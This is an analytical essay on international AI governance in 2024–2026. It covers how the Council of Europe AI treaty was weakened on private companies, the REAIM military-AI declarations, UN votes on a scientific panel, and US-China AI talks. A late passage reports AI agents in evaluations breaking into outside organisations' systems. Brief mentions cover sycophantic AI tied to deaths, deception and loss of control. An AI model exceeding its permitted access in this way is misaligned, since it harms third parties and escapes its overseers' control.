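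The treaty was always going to be fairly general. *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (Stoyanova, 2025) describes a 2020 feasibility study that set out the advantages of a "framework" treaty, which states broad principles and leaves governments to decide how to apply them. Such a treaty would avoid detailed rules that might be premature or obstruct innovation, and more states would be willing to join it. Vague wording in the treaty is therefore not by itself evidence that anyone objected.

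Each of the Council's 46 members had a vote in the negotiating committee, which Thomas Schneider chaired. The United States, Canada, Japan and Israel took part as non-voting observers. The United States therefore could not block the treaty and, like a government at an AI summit, could only withhold its signature.

The United States had a place in the group that negotiated the wording, but campaign groups did not. The Council of Europe's *3rd Plenary Meeting* (2023) records that the committee had restricted its drafting group to potential parties to the treaty. The campaign groups asked to at least observe, and four member states supported closer observation. The committee kept its rule but offered the groups a chance to comment before and after each drafting session. Statewatch's *Council of Europe Convention on Artificial Intelligence* blames the United States for the exclusion, but the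 official record does not confirm this.

### From a duty to a choice

| Version | Rule on private companies | National security and defence |
|---|---|---|
| Revised zero draft, January 2023 | The treaty applies "regardless of whether these activities are undertaken by public or private actors" | Excludes national defence only |
| Working draft, July 2023 | The treaty applies to AI systems that could interfere with human rights, with no mention of who runs them | Governments may use exceptions that the law already allows them |
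| Draft of December 2023 | Three options, from full coverage to "appropriate steps" | Four options on security; excludes defence |
| Adopted text, 2024 | Each party "shall address risks and impacts" from companies and chooses how | No duty to apply the treaty to national security; excludes defence |

The first of these versions, the Council of Europe's *Revised Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), was less strict on companies than its scope suggests. In services such as health, housing and employment, governments had to make AI compatible with existing law only "insofar as" that law required companies to respect human rights. A country with few such laws would have had little to enforce. The articles on privacy and legal liability had no such limit.

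By July, the Council of Europe's *Consolidated Working Draft of the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) had dropped the words "public or private actors". Stoyanova treats this as the end of direct regulation of companies, since the drafters also removed the definitions of AI "providers" and "users". But the article still applied to any AI system that might interfere with human rights, whoever ran it. It was also a proposal by the chair that the committee had not yet discussed. The drafters may have removed the disputed words to avoid the argument over them.

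The draft that the Council of Europe (2023) published in December shows the dispute. Option A kept the broad July wording. Option B applied the treaty to public authorities and anyone acting for them, and required governments to take "appropriate steps" about private entities. Option C covered everyone in principle, but required governments only to "address progressively" the risks that companies created.

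The final rule, which the committee settled in March 2024, combines B and C. Under the treaty (Council of Europe, 2024), each party "shall apply" the convention to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For all other companies, each party "shall address risks and impacts" in a way that fits the treaty's purpose. It must declare whether it will do this by applying the treaty's principles and obligations to these companies or by "taking other appropriate measures", and it can change its declaration at any time.

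The second choice gives a government wide discretion. The Council of Europe's explanatory report still states the aim of making both public and private actors comply with human rights standards. But Stoyanova quotes another passage from the report, which says the duty "does not necessarily require additional legislation" and governments may use voluntary measures. The promises the White House collected from AI companies in 2023 might have been enough to meet this duty.

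### What Washington and Brussels wanted

The American objection was public before the July draft appeared. In June 2023, *EU’s AI ambitions at risk as US pushes to water down*, a report by the news site Euractiv, described an American-led push to exclude private companies from the treaty. By January 2024, the United States, Canada, Israel, Japan and Britain (the only one of the five with a vote) had threatened not to sign if the treaty applied to companies, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *International Treaty on AI Hits Roadblock on Coverage of Private Companies*.

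Hoxtell's interviews suggest that the Biden administration wanted a treaty about governments' use of AI. It hoped that democracies would agree on what uses were acceptable, partly to set themselves apart from China. Congress had not decided how to regulate AI companies, and American negotiators did not want to get ahead of it. Industry also wanted companies left out. In a letter to Secretary of State Antony Blinken on 24 January 2024, SIIA (2024), an American software trade group, opposed any "binding standards for private industry" and warned against giving up authority to "an unelected European body". The letter came at least seven months after the American position became known, so it cannot have prompted that position.

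The European Commission, which negotiated for the EU, wanted the treaty to cover companies by default. Digital Watch's *EU challenges US-led bid to exclude private sector* attributes this to concern about human rights in the private sector. In January 2024 the Americans proposed that the treaty cover companies only if their government opted them in, while the Commission offered to let governments opt their companies out. The adopted text has no default, and no party can exempt its companies completely, so neither side got exactly what it asked for. The result is much closer to the American position than to the draft of January 2023.

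The EU had little to lose by giving way, because its own AI Act was about to impose detailed rules on companies in all 27 member states, and EU officials knew that complying with the act would satisfy the treaty. Hoxtell reports that Germany, France, Spain and several other members, along with the Commission, considered wide participation more important than an ambitious text. The loss is greater in countries without a comparable law, where the treaty might have been the first binding rule on how companies use AI.

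### National security

National security is a less clear case of American pressure. The first draft excluded defence but not security. By December there were four competing proposals on security, one of which would have let a government take any measures "that it determines are necessary", within its obligations under international law. The adopted text is less permissive than that proposal but looser than the closest December option, which exempted work to protect "essential" security interests "if" the work complied with international law. The adopted text drops "essential" and replaces "if" with "with the understanding that", which makes compliance closer to an assumption than a condition.

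Nobody has published which governments asked for these changes. Digital Watch's *Convention on AI faces further dilution following deadlock in negotiations* traces the exemptions for security, defence and law enforcement to the Commission's wish to match the AI Act. If so, the Commission, the main defender of strict rules for companies, was among those who wanted looser rules for security services, and the exemptions may not have been a concession to any objector.

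### Twenty-one signatures and one ratification

All five governments that had threatened to stay out have signed. The United States, Britain and Israel signed on 5 September 2024, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, whose most recent entry is Albania's signature on 15 June 2026. Canada and Japan followed on 11 February 2025, the day the United States and Britain refused to sign the Paris summit statement. Uruguay is the only other country on the list from outside the Council of Europe, so without the concession the treaty might have been almost entirely European.

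However, signing a treaty does not make it binding, and of the 21 signatories only the EU has ratified this one. It did so on 15 May 2026, at a meeting of ministers in Chișinău (Council of Europe, 2026). Wahl explains in *Anniversary of CoE's AI Convention* that the treaty needs five ratifications to enter into force, including at least three from members of the Council of Europe. The EU is not a member, so at least three members still have to ratify before the treaty can enter into force.

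The United States signed the convention under the Biden administration but has neither ratified it nor declared how it would treat companies. The status table shows no withdrawal by the Trump administration, but ratification is unlikely because that administration's delegate told the New Delhi summit that it totally rejected global governance of AI. The other governments therefore permanently weakened the rule to satisfy an administration that left office four months after signing.

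None of the five governments that asked for the change has yet accepted a legal duty in return for it. But it would be unfair to blame only them for the slow progress. Norway accepted the stricter rule on the day it signed and has not ratified either, and two years is not a long time for a treaty.

The declarations made so far give some idea of the choice's effects. Norway will apply the treaty's principles and obligations to companies, and the EU will do the same through the AI Act. Ukraine chose "other appropriate measures", although reports do not name it among the governments that opposed covering companies. The disadvantage of meeting an objection by changing the text for everyone is that a country that might have accepted the original rule can take the easier one too.

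### Wider now, stricter later

Defenders of the compromise can point to the preamble, which provides for "further instruments" on specific issues. Governments could agree on a stricter protocol for companies once more countries have joined and their own laws have caught up. The ozone treaties developed this way, with a general convention in 1985 and the Montreal Protocol two years later. Hoxtell also argues that the treaty's flexibility makes it more accessible to countries worldwide and easier to adapt as the technology changes. Irish Tech News reported that when the treaty opened for signature, the Council of Europe's secretary general, Marija Pejčinović Burić, called it "a strong and balanced text" with "potentially global reach".

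Gilligan's argument about broad and deep agreements would also support the choice clause, which lets a reluctant government promise less without forcing Norway or the EU to do the same. On that view, the United States lowered the minimum commitment but not the level that willing governments could choose.

That defence would be stronger if the reluctant countries had ratified, because a protocol binds only the states that accept it, and a government that avoided the duty in 2024 can refuse it again. States can also change their declarations in either direction, so a future Norwegian government could switch to "other appropriate measures" as easily as Ukraine could switch away from them.

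Critics thought the concessions too great even before anyone knew who would ratify. More than 90 organisations and academics wrote to the negotiators, warning of a "hollowed-out Convention", according to CAIDP, an American group that campaigns on AI policy. ARTICLE 19's *EU AI convention must not contain rights carve outs* reproduces the letter, which demanded equal treatment of the public and private sectors and no blanket exemption for security or defence. CADE's *EU data watchdog expresses concerns over Council of Europe’s AI treaty* reports that the EU's data protection supervisor called the weakened text a "missed opportunity". The Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly welcomed the treaty but regretted that it did not cover public and private actors "to an equal extent", according to CAIDP's *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty*.

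The exemption is large, as the critics say, because companies build and run most AI systems. But the duty on public authorities covers decisions people often cannot avoid, such as those about benefits, policing and immigration. Despite its complaints, CAIDP recognised "the significance of the outcome".

### What a binding text changes

Unlike the summit declarations, the treaty uses "shall" throughout. Governments have more reason to object to binding language, as the Americans did over the Paris climate agreement. A sentence about companies in a summit declaration would not have committed Congress to anything, so the Biden administration might well have accepted it. Governments may therefore fight less hard over similar wording at a summit than they did over the convention.

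A treaty provision can use binding language and still require very little. The July 2023 draft would have required governments to "take the necessary measures" to make AI compatible with human rights. The adopted text requires them to "adopt or maintain" measures, so a government that considers its existing laws sufficient can comply by keeping them. That part of the treaty may be an uncontroversial commitment for many signatories, even though it uses "shall".

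On the rule for companies, though, the case has all three pieces of evidence for dilution. The link between the objection and the change rests on press reports and interviews, because the Council of Europe keeps governments' positions confidential. Stoyanova asked the secretariat for the preparatory papers and learned that they were not public. Still, the first draft named private actors and the Commission argued for covering them, which does not fit the main rival explanation, that the drafters wanted a mild rule all along.

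The United States obtained the change even though it had no vote or veto. The members could have adopted Option A and left the United States out, but enough of them preferred a treaty with wider membership. A summit host faces the same choice, but it knows on the day whether its concession has worked. The Council of Europe's members had to make theirs before they could know whether the United States would ratify.

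## Military AI and the United Nations: going ahead without the objector

The Council of Europe's members weakened their treaty to win an American signature, but the United States has not ratified it. In February 2026, two other groups of governments went ahead without the United States. One endorsed a declaration on military AI that neither the United States nor China would join. A week later, a majority in the UN General Assembly outvoted the United States on the membership of a scientific panel.

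### Three summits on military AI

The Netherlands and South Korea started the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). These are separate from the series that began at Bletchley Park but work in a similar way. Each summit has produced a non-binding text that governments can choose to endorse.

| Summit | Text | Endorsing states | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | Call to Action | 57 or more than 60, depending on the count | Yes | Yes |
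| Seoul, September 2024 | Blueprint for Action | 61 | Yes | No |
| A Coruña, Spain, February 2026 | Pathways to Action | 35 at the summit, later 45 | No | No |

Just Security's *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit* gives the lower count for The Hague and includes every permanent member of the UN Security Council except Russia in it. South China Morning Post's *US, China, other nations urge ‘responsible’ use of military artificial intelligence* gives the higher count. *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026), a Reuters report in Dawn, states that China joined neither of the first two texts, but the other two accounts agree that it joined the first.

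In the 25-point Call to Action that REAIM (2023) issued at The Hague, governments recognise that they "do not and cannot fully comprehend" what AI will mean for armed forces. They promise to work to keep humans responsible for decisions, and they invite states to write national strategies. The South China Morning Post called the text modest and reported that human rights experts had complained that it did not deal with AI-guided drones.

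The governments in Seoul were more specific about weapons. In the Blueprint from REAIM (2024), they call it "especially crucial to maintain human control and involvement" in every action critical to a decision to use nuclear weapons. They also want human judgement and control over the use of force, and stress the need to keep AI from helping anyone acquire weapons of mass destruction. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, told Reuters that the first summit had been about shared understanding and "now we are getting more towards action", according to Swissinfo. The South Korean Ministry of Foreign Affairs counted 61 supporters. Participants had come from 96 countries, according to Daum's *Seoul summit charts framework on responsible AI military use* (2024), so even then many governments that took an interest did not endorse the result.

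At A Coruña, 85 countries attended and 35 endorsed the text on the closing day. The list stayed open afterwards, and the Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) now lists 45 countries. They include Britain, France and Pakistan, which have nuclear weapons, as well as Ukraine, Turkey and South Korea.

### Whether the third text was stronger

| Subject | Seoul, 2024 | A Coruña, 2026 |
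|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Human control is "especially crucial" | Not mentioned |
| Use of force | "Human judgement and control" | AI decision aids should "support, not replace" human judgement |
| Legal reviews of weapons | "Encourage" effective procedures | "Conduct" the reviews |
| Record-keeping | Efforts to improve traceability "need to continue" | "Maintain audit trails", with a way to report incidents |
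| Testing | "Commit to" further discussion | Write testing requirements into doctrine and procurement |
| Avoiding escalation | "Encourage" measures to build trust and reduce risk | Voluntary measures, including "considering" crisis-communication arrangements |

In the Seoul text, 16 of the 20 points open with a verb such as "affirm", "recognize" or "stress", so a government could satisfy them just by agreeing with them. Most recommendations in the A Coruña text, REAIM (2026), open with a verb that calls for action, such as "ensure", "conduct" or "maintain". To follow them, a defence ministry that kept no audit trails for its AI systems would have to start keeping them. The A Coruña text is therefore stronger on routine military practice, though it is weaker on nuclear weapons and the use of force.

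The stronger verbs are less demanding than they look. In both texts the actions follow the words "we invite all stakeholders", which makes them invitations to governments, companies and universities, including the endorsing governments themselves. Legal reviews of new weapons are also not a new commitment for most of the endorsers, because a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions already requires them.

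The A Coruña document uses the word "risk" more than a dozen times, lists loss of control among the risks, and mentions that artificial general intelligence could arrive before anyone knows how to check that it is reliable. Britain and France endorsed it, and two weeks later they also endorsed the New Delhi declaration, which does not contain the word "risk". The comparison is rough, since it would be hard to write about AI in war without mentioning risk. But it suggests that the two governments had not lost interest in the subject, and that the omission in New Delhi reflected the other countries involved or the host's plans.

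The most interesting omission from the A Coruña text is the nuclear clause. *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), a commentary from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, finds this unsurprising because nuclear-armed states do not want conditions on how they use their arsenals. It cites a 2025 General Assembly resolution on AI and nuclear weapons that every nuclear-armed state opposed or abstained on. Those states include Britain, France and Pakistan, which all endorsed the A Coruña text without the clause, so it looks as if the text was diluted for their benefit.

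However, the United States had accepted the clause in Seoul, so nuclear-armed states do not always refuse such wording. The US government had changed since then, and the drafters may have hoped the new administration would sign too. They also left out "inclusive" and "human-centric", which are both in the Seoul text, and the Trump administration was known to dislike the word "inclusive". If Spain made these changes for the Americans, it weakened the text and still did not get their signature. No earlier draft is available to confirm this.

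Some omissions from summit declarations can be explained without an objecting state. The Global Commission on REAIM, an expert group that reported in September 2025, made five core recommendations, and the governments at A Coruña took up two. They left out a binding agreement on human control of nuclear weapons, a permanent forum for dialogue and a central network of experts. RSIS attributes the last two omissions to the cost of running new bodies.

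### Why so many governments stayed out

The United States did not publicly explain its refusal. Delegates told Reuters that strained relations between Washington and its European allies had made some countries hesitant to sign joint agreements. Yasmin Afina, a UN researcher who advised on the process, said some governments were uncomfortable about endorsing more concrete policies. Her explanation fits the change in verbs and implies that some participants found the text controversial.

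Brekelmans described the problem as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each government wants responsible limits but does not want to be the only one observing them. Downs and colleagues described the same enforcement problem for treaties, and it affects the endorsers too. They agree to share information about national policies only "where consistent with national security", so each of them can withhold it.

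China's position is harder to work out. According to the official summary translated in Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*, the head of its delegation, Li Chijiang, told the summit that countries should "ensure that relevant weapon systems always remain under human control". That is firmer than anything in the declaration, which China did not endorse. Li also called for the UN to play a role, as China had at The Hague in 2023, so Beijing may have objected more to the forum than to the declaration's contents.

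Jin Liang, a reporter for the state-run Beijing Daily, offered a fuller but unofficial explanation. Jin wrote that China found terms such as "responsible use" vague and feared that the rules would lock in the West's technological lead. Jin also wrote that both China and the United States thought the declaration lacked binding force and was hardly worth signing. These reasons do not fit together very well, since a declaration too weak to bind anyone could not do much to hold back Chinese research. However, a government might still worry that voluntary principles would later become binding.

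Military AI is on the UN's agenda despite the dispute. RSIS notes that the Netherlands and South Korea also sponsored General Assembly resolutions on military AI in 2024 and 2025, to take ideas from the summits to a wider group of states. The second resolution called for a three-day informal exchange in Geneva.

### What majority voting changes

Each of the 193 members of the General Assembly has one vote, and none has a veto. Most resolutions need more yes votes than no votes, but important questions, such as recommendations on peace and security, need a two-thirds majority. Abstentions do not count either way.

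Majority voting prevents the least willing state from dictating the text. In the five-state example, level 6 would win a simple majority against any other level, because three states prefer it to anything lower and three prefer it to anything higher. State 1 could vote no, but it could not lower the level to 2. It would not have to obey the result, though, because the Assembly's resolutions are mostly recommendations. The Assembly can set up a panel and appoint its members over an objection, but it cannot make a government test AI models.

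Sponsors therefore still try to avoid a vote, and the Assembly adopts most of its resolutions without one. An objector can win concessions during negotiations by threatening to call for a vote, so majority voting reduces the pressure to dilute a text but does not eliminate it.

Voting also gives more influence to states with positions in the middle, and most UN members have no frontier AI company. A majority could outvote Washington without wanting strict rules for frontier models, since many members are more concerned about getting access to AI at all.

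### A resolution that nobody opposed

On 26 August 2025 the UN General Assembly created two bodies by consensus and gave neither the power to regulate. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts, who write an annual report summarising existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and effects. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a meeting where governments and others discuss policy.

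The United States let the AI resolution through, although it was willing to stand alone on another text that day. According to the official United Nations summary, *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*, it demanded a vote on a routine text about cooperation with a group of former Soviet republics and lost by 114 to 1, with 19 abstentions. American diplomats could have demanded a vote on the AI resolution too, so they either found it tolerable or did not think it worth contesting.

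It is hard to tell what the negotiators had weakened by then. Iraq's delegate, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of developing countries, said its members had shown "considerable flexibility" but insisted they had not compromised on their core priorities, such as help building their own capacity. He did not say what they had given up. The European Union also had demands, including scientific independence for the panel and a role in the Dialogue for participants other than governments, so the developing countries may have made their concessions to Europe, to Washington or to both. No public evidence shows that negotiators removed a stronger provision after an American objection.

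### The vote on the panel's members

Six months later, Secretary-General António Guterres presented his 40 candidates, and the United States asked for a recorded vote. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* reports that the American delegate registered a "strong objection" to the panel "as currently constituted". She called both the panel and the Dialogue "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and wanted the UN to focus on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid.

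The Assembly approved the list on 12 February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay opposed. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, Ukraine because of the Russian nominee's links to Russian state institutions. America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, along with Russia and China, according to an AP report in Newsday. About 70 members did not vote.

This is a clear case of outvoting, since all 40 experts took their seats and the majority conceded nothing. The vote also shows how little consensus can reveal about what a government thinks. The August resolution alone would suggest that the United States supported it, but by February the same administration was calling both bodies an overreach.

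The New Delhi summit opened four days after the vote, and the United States endorsed its declaration. The United States was therefore willing to join a text that took note of voluntary initiatives, but it opposed a panel whose experts would write a report whether or not the United States agreed with their conclusions.

Some governments that supported the panel also made requests. Britain urged the panel's members to agree among themselves on how to use evidence and handle disagreements, and to publish the procedures. China wanted capacity-building to be a core issue. Neither made its vote conditional on its request being met.

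### The panel's first report

The experts finished a preliminary report in about three months and published it on 1 July 2026. They come from 37 countries and serve in a personal capacity. The co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, who also chairs the International AI Safety Report, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. The report covers seven subjects, from AI science to child safety, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026).

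Ressa said the panel included only findings with broad scientific consensus, according to The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026). Even with that restriction, she summed up the conclusions as "the pace is not slowing; the power is concentrating; and control is not guaranteed." The panel linked several severe mental health incidents, including deaths, to AI systems that tell users what they want to hear. According to Business Standard's *Unchecked AI may pose catastrophic risks, warns UN panel preliminary report*, it also found that the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every four to seven months, and it identified deception and loss of control as dangers.

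Experts can probably agree on a strong statement more easily than governments can, because agreeing commits them to less. When Bengio writes that control is not guaranteed, he doesn't have to promise a budget or restrict a national industry. The panel urged governments to cooperate more and invest in technical expertise, but governments are free to ignore the advice.

The Indian Express' *Why the UN’s first scientific report on AI wants governments to act* quotes the UN panel's judgement that existing governance measures "rarely measure real-world effectiveness" and that institutions for independent assessment "remain embryonic". A more comprehensive report is due in 2027.

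### The first Global Dialogue

The Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Its co-chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, had spent six months gathering more than 1,500 written submissions. Only governments put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first, according to the UN press release in EIN Presswire's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026). This supports the suspicion that removing the American veto would not by itself lead governments to demand strict safety rules.

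Estonia's ambassador, Rein Tammsaar, hoped the meeting would "spark AI's San Francisco moment", a reference to the 1945 conference where governments adopted the UN Charter. The results were far more modest. Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026) reports general calls for adaptable rules, a smaller digital divide and more cooperation, and does not mention a negotiated text. Participants wanted to move "from abstract ethics to concrete implementation", but no government is reported to have promised to implement anything specific.

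The Dialogue was set up for discussion and had only two days, so it would be unfair to treat this as a failure of negotiation. More than 500 of the submissions asked for the process to continue, and the second session will take place in New York in May 2027, according to Xinhua's Chinese-language service.

At another UN meeting in Geneva that week, Annalena Baerbock, the president of the General Assembly, said agreement among 193 states was "almost impossible" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?*). The Assembly can pass a resolution without all 193 agreeing, but it needs the countries with the leading AI companies on board if it wants those companies to change what they do.

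### What the absent states could have added

The panel's figures indicate roughly how much a text can cover without the United States. The United States hosts 75 percent of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, and China hosts 15 percent. American institutions produced 59 notable models in 2025, compared with 35 from China and 13 from everywhere else.

In the five-state example, the other states do better to accept a weak rule that includes the objector once the objector's share reaches 71 percent. The United States alone is slightly above that threshold in computing power. Its share of models is only 55 percent, and on that measure the others do better to go ahead without it. If China also stays out, the missing share is close to 90 percent on either measure, and a rule about testing frontier models would cover very little.

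A scientific report depends much less on which governments take part. Researchers can study American models without the American government's support, and every government can read the result. But the panel warned that existing safety tools often rely on the limited test data that companies choose to disclose. Although the American government could not stop the panel from publishing, it could have helped by encouraging American companies to share more data.

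The UN has also involved those companies through the AI for Good Global Commission, which it launched in July 2026. The commission's more than 40 members include heads of state and executives from Nvidia, Amazon and Microsoft. Stokel-Walker describes its work as practical rather than regulatory, aimed at widening access to AI and building trust. It requires little of the American companies that have joined, and critics complain that it has no members from universities or civil society.

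How useful it is to go ahead without the objector depends on the recommendation. A country that trains its officers to understand an AI system's limits, or keeps records that let investigators trace a mistaken strike, may protect civilians whatever its rivals do. The 45 endorsers include some countries with large armed forces, and one endorser, Ukraine, is using AI-enabled drones in a war.

Crisis communication requires both governments to take part. Pakistan endorsed the A Coruña text without India, Ukraine without Russia, South Korea without North Korea, and Japan without China. Only one government in each of the pairs where escalation is most likely has therefore endorsed the recommendation to consider arrangements for avoiding unintended escalation.

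The extreme case is the General Assembly's 2025 resolution on AI and nuclear weapons, which passed without a yes vote from any nuclear-armed state. The states that voted for it could say more than the governments at A Coruña did because they had no nuclear arsenals of their own to restrict. Their votes may strengthen the expectation that humans should control nuclear launches, but only the nuclear-armed states can decide how their launch systems work.

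RSIS says it is unclear whether there will be a fourth REAIM summit and suggests that a future one may need to focus on putting safeguards into practice instead of writing another text. The endorsers could do much of that at home. For example, a defence ministry can start keeping audit trails without a new declaration or an American signature.

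## Agreements among fewer states: the US-China talks and Pax Silica

The governments that endorsed the A Coruña text and approved the UN panel did so without the United States, where most frontier AI development takes place. The opposite approach is to include the United States and leave out almost all other countries. According to the UN panel, the United States and China together have about 90 percent of the computing power in the largest AI clusters. Their leaders discussed AI at three meetings in 2026. The United States also leads Pax Silica, a group of friendly governments that excludes China.

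Reducing the number of parties allows a stronger agreement only if the most reluctant state is left out. In the five-state example, State 1 and State 9 negotiating alone could still agree only to level 2 or below. A weak agreement between the two leading powers might be worth having anyway. Multiplying an agreement's level by the share of development it covers gives a crude measure of what it achieves. If the two powers account for 90 percent of development, a level 2 agreement between them scores 1.8, while a level 7 agreement among all the other states scores 0.7.

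### A dialogue and a channel for incidents

President Donald Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, and he and President Xi Jinping agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). In September Xi visited Washington, and each government then published its own list of results.

China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs lists AI seventh of eight items in *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026). The two sides agreed to establish an AI Dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", with the next exchange in November, and to set up a communication channel for AI incidents. The White House's version, quoted in Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026), is almost the same, but uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for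 AI.

The White House said both leaders had agreed to use the new name. China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint, and kept "artificial intelligence" in its own list. A joint declaration would have required the two governments to settle on one term. They avoided that argument by using separate lists, but they have no common text, so the agreement consists of whatever appears in both lists.

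The governments also disagree about what the talks are for. A Chinese spokesman, Guo Jiakun, called them an "important pathway for global AI for good and for all" and wanted the UN to have a central role in governing AI, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. Michael Kratsios, who in New Delhi had rejected global governance, wrote that the dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

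Neither list defines an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, adds that it is unclear what each side would have to tell the other, and mentions that some people have compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone". The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, but they did not promise until 1971 to notify each other immediately of an accident that might detonate a nuclear weapon. The AI channel does not yet come with a comparable promise. A channel is also of little use if one side doesn't answer, and China declined a call from the American defence secretary in February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

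### What the leaders agreed in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, during the annual summit of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC). They do not appear to have issued a joint text on AI, so any account of the outcome has to rely on what each side said afterwards.

Trump told NBC that he and Xi both wanted at least "minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). At the White House the next day, he announced "joint guardrails, the two of us". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he did not say what the guardrails would contain, when the two governments would negotiate them or how they would apply.

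The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, was more specific, saying that both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) cites a different account from Xinhua, in which Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to prevent security risks and "ensure that AI remains under human control". This is a proposal by Xi rather than an agreement, and the quoted words do not mention armed forces.

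| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Guardrails | Agreed, but the leaders did not define them | No known confirmation |
| Human control | Agreed, for military decisions | Xi called for joint work to keep AI under human control |
| Testing before release | Bessent expected an exchange of best practices | No known confirmation |
| Incident channel | Agreed in September | Agreed in September |

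Bessent's own account also varies within the same interview. He said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and then spoke only of "major" military actions. A drone that chooses and attacks a single vehicle on its own would break the broader rule, but perhaps not the narrower one. Without a written text, nobody outside the two governments can tell which rule they accepted, or whether they accepted the same one.

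It is also unclear whether the November dialogue took place. Bessent said on 10 November that the Shenzhen meeting would advance it, but neither government is known to have announced a session between officials that month. The leaders' conversation may have served as the promised dialogue, since the September lists did not specify who would attend.

Who attends could matter a good deal. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls an earlier US-China meeting on AI, held in Geneva in May 2024, "a mismatch". The United States sent technical experts, while the Chinese delegation included political and foreign policy officials. Brookings also lists subjects the new talks would have to address, including openly released models, China's access to American models, and US controls on chip exports.

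### Whether either side has to do anything it opposes

The US and China have so far made only uncontroversial commitments, by the standard used for the summit declarations. Both governments wanted to hold talks. The channel does not oblige either government to report anything, so each can keep an incident to itself. Nobody has defined the guardrails, so they cannot yet require anything.

Both sides had already supported human control over military AI. In November 2024 Xi and Joe Biden, then the American president, affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The head of China's delegation at A Coruña had also called for weapons to remain under human control. If Bessent is right, the Shenzhen understanding extends the 2024 one from nuclear weapons to all major operations. The extension would change behaviour only if one of the armed forces had planned to launch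 such an operation without a human decision.

After the September meeting, Trump said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that he claimed a lead over China of at least a year and added, "I'm not looking to open it up." On 19 November, the day of the Shenzhen meeting, he said that he opposed strong regulation of AI and would not allow it.

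Bessent's aims for the talks had more substance. On 10 November, he said that both sides expected to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before release, according to HeadTopics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026). Such an exchange would not oblige either country to test anything. It might still be awkward for both, because officials who explain how they test for a dangerous capability also reveal something about what their models can do. That conflicts with Trump's wish not to share American advances, so the testing talks may be the first part of the dialogue that requires either side to give something up.

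Bessent also suggested discussing how to respond to AI agents that nobody can control and to the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state actors. These closely resemble the two dangers that ministers in Seoul named in 2024, in a statement that China did not join. The New Delhi signatories mentioned neither. Two governments can therefore at least put dangers on their agenda that 91 countries and organisations left out of a declaration, although this requires less of them than signing a statement about those dangers.

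### Why Washington was willing to talk

Trump agreed to talks with China three months after Kratsios's speech in New Delhi, a decision mostly consistent with that speech. Talks between two governments give no power to an international body, and Kratsios restated his objection when he defended the dialogue in September. The administration had also signed a separate statement with India during the New Delhi summit, so it was already willing to make bilateral agreements on AI. Its preference for such agreements explains the form of the talks, but not why Washington wanted to talk to China.

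One possible reason is that AI agents broke into other organisations' systems that summer. In July, agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR reported in August that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents took part in the attack. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April.

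If such an agent broke into a Chinese bank or ministry, Beijing might take it for an American attack. Bessent said the dialogue was partly meant to prevent a misunderstanding between the two countries' systems, and he had focused on the incident channel in talks before the September meeting. In those talks, the United States proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threatened national security, according to Stan.

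The incidents cannot explain the decision to hold talks, though, because the leaders had already made it in May. South China Morning Post (2026) reported then that the spread of AI had already increased both governments' concern about misuse. The incidents better explain the channel the two sides added in September, since the Chinese announcement in May mentioned a dialogue but no channel. Even this explanation rests on timing and on Bessent's choice of subjects, because neither government is known to have named the Hugging Face attack as its reason.

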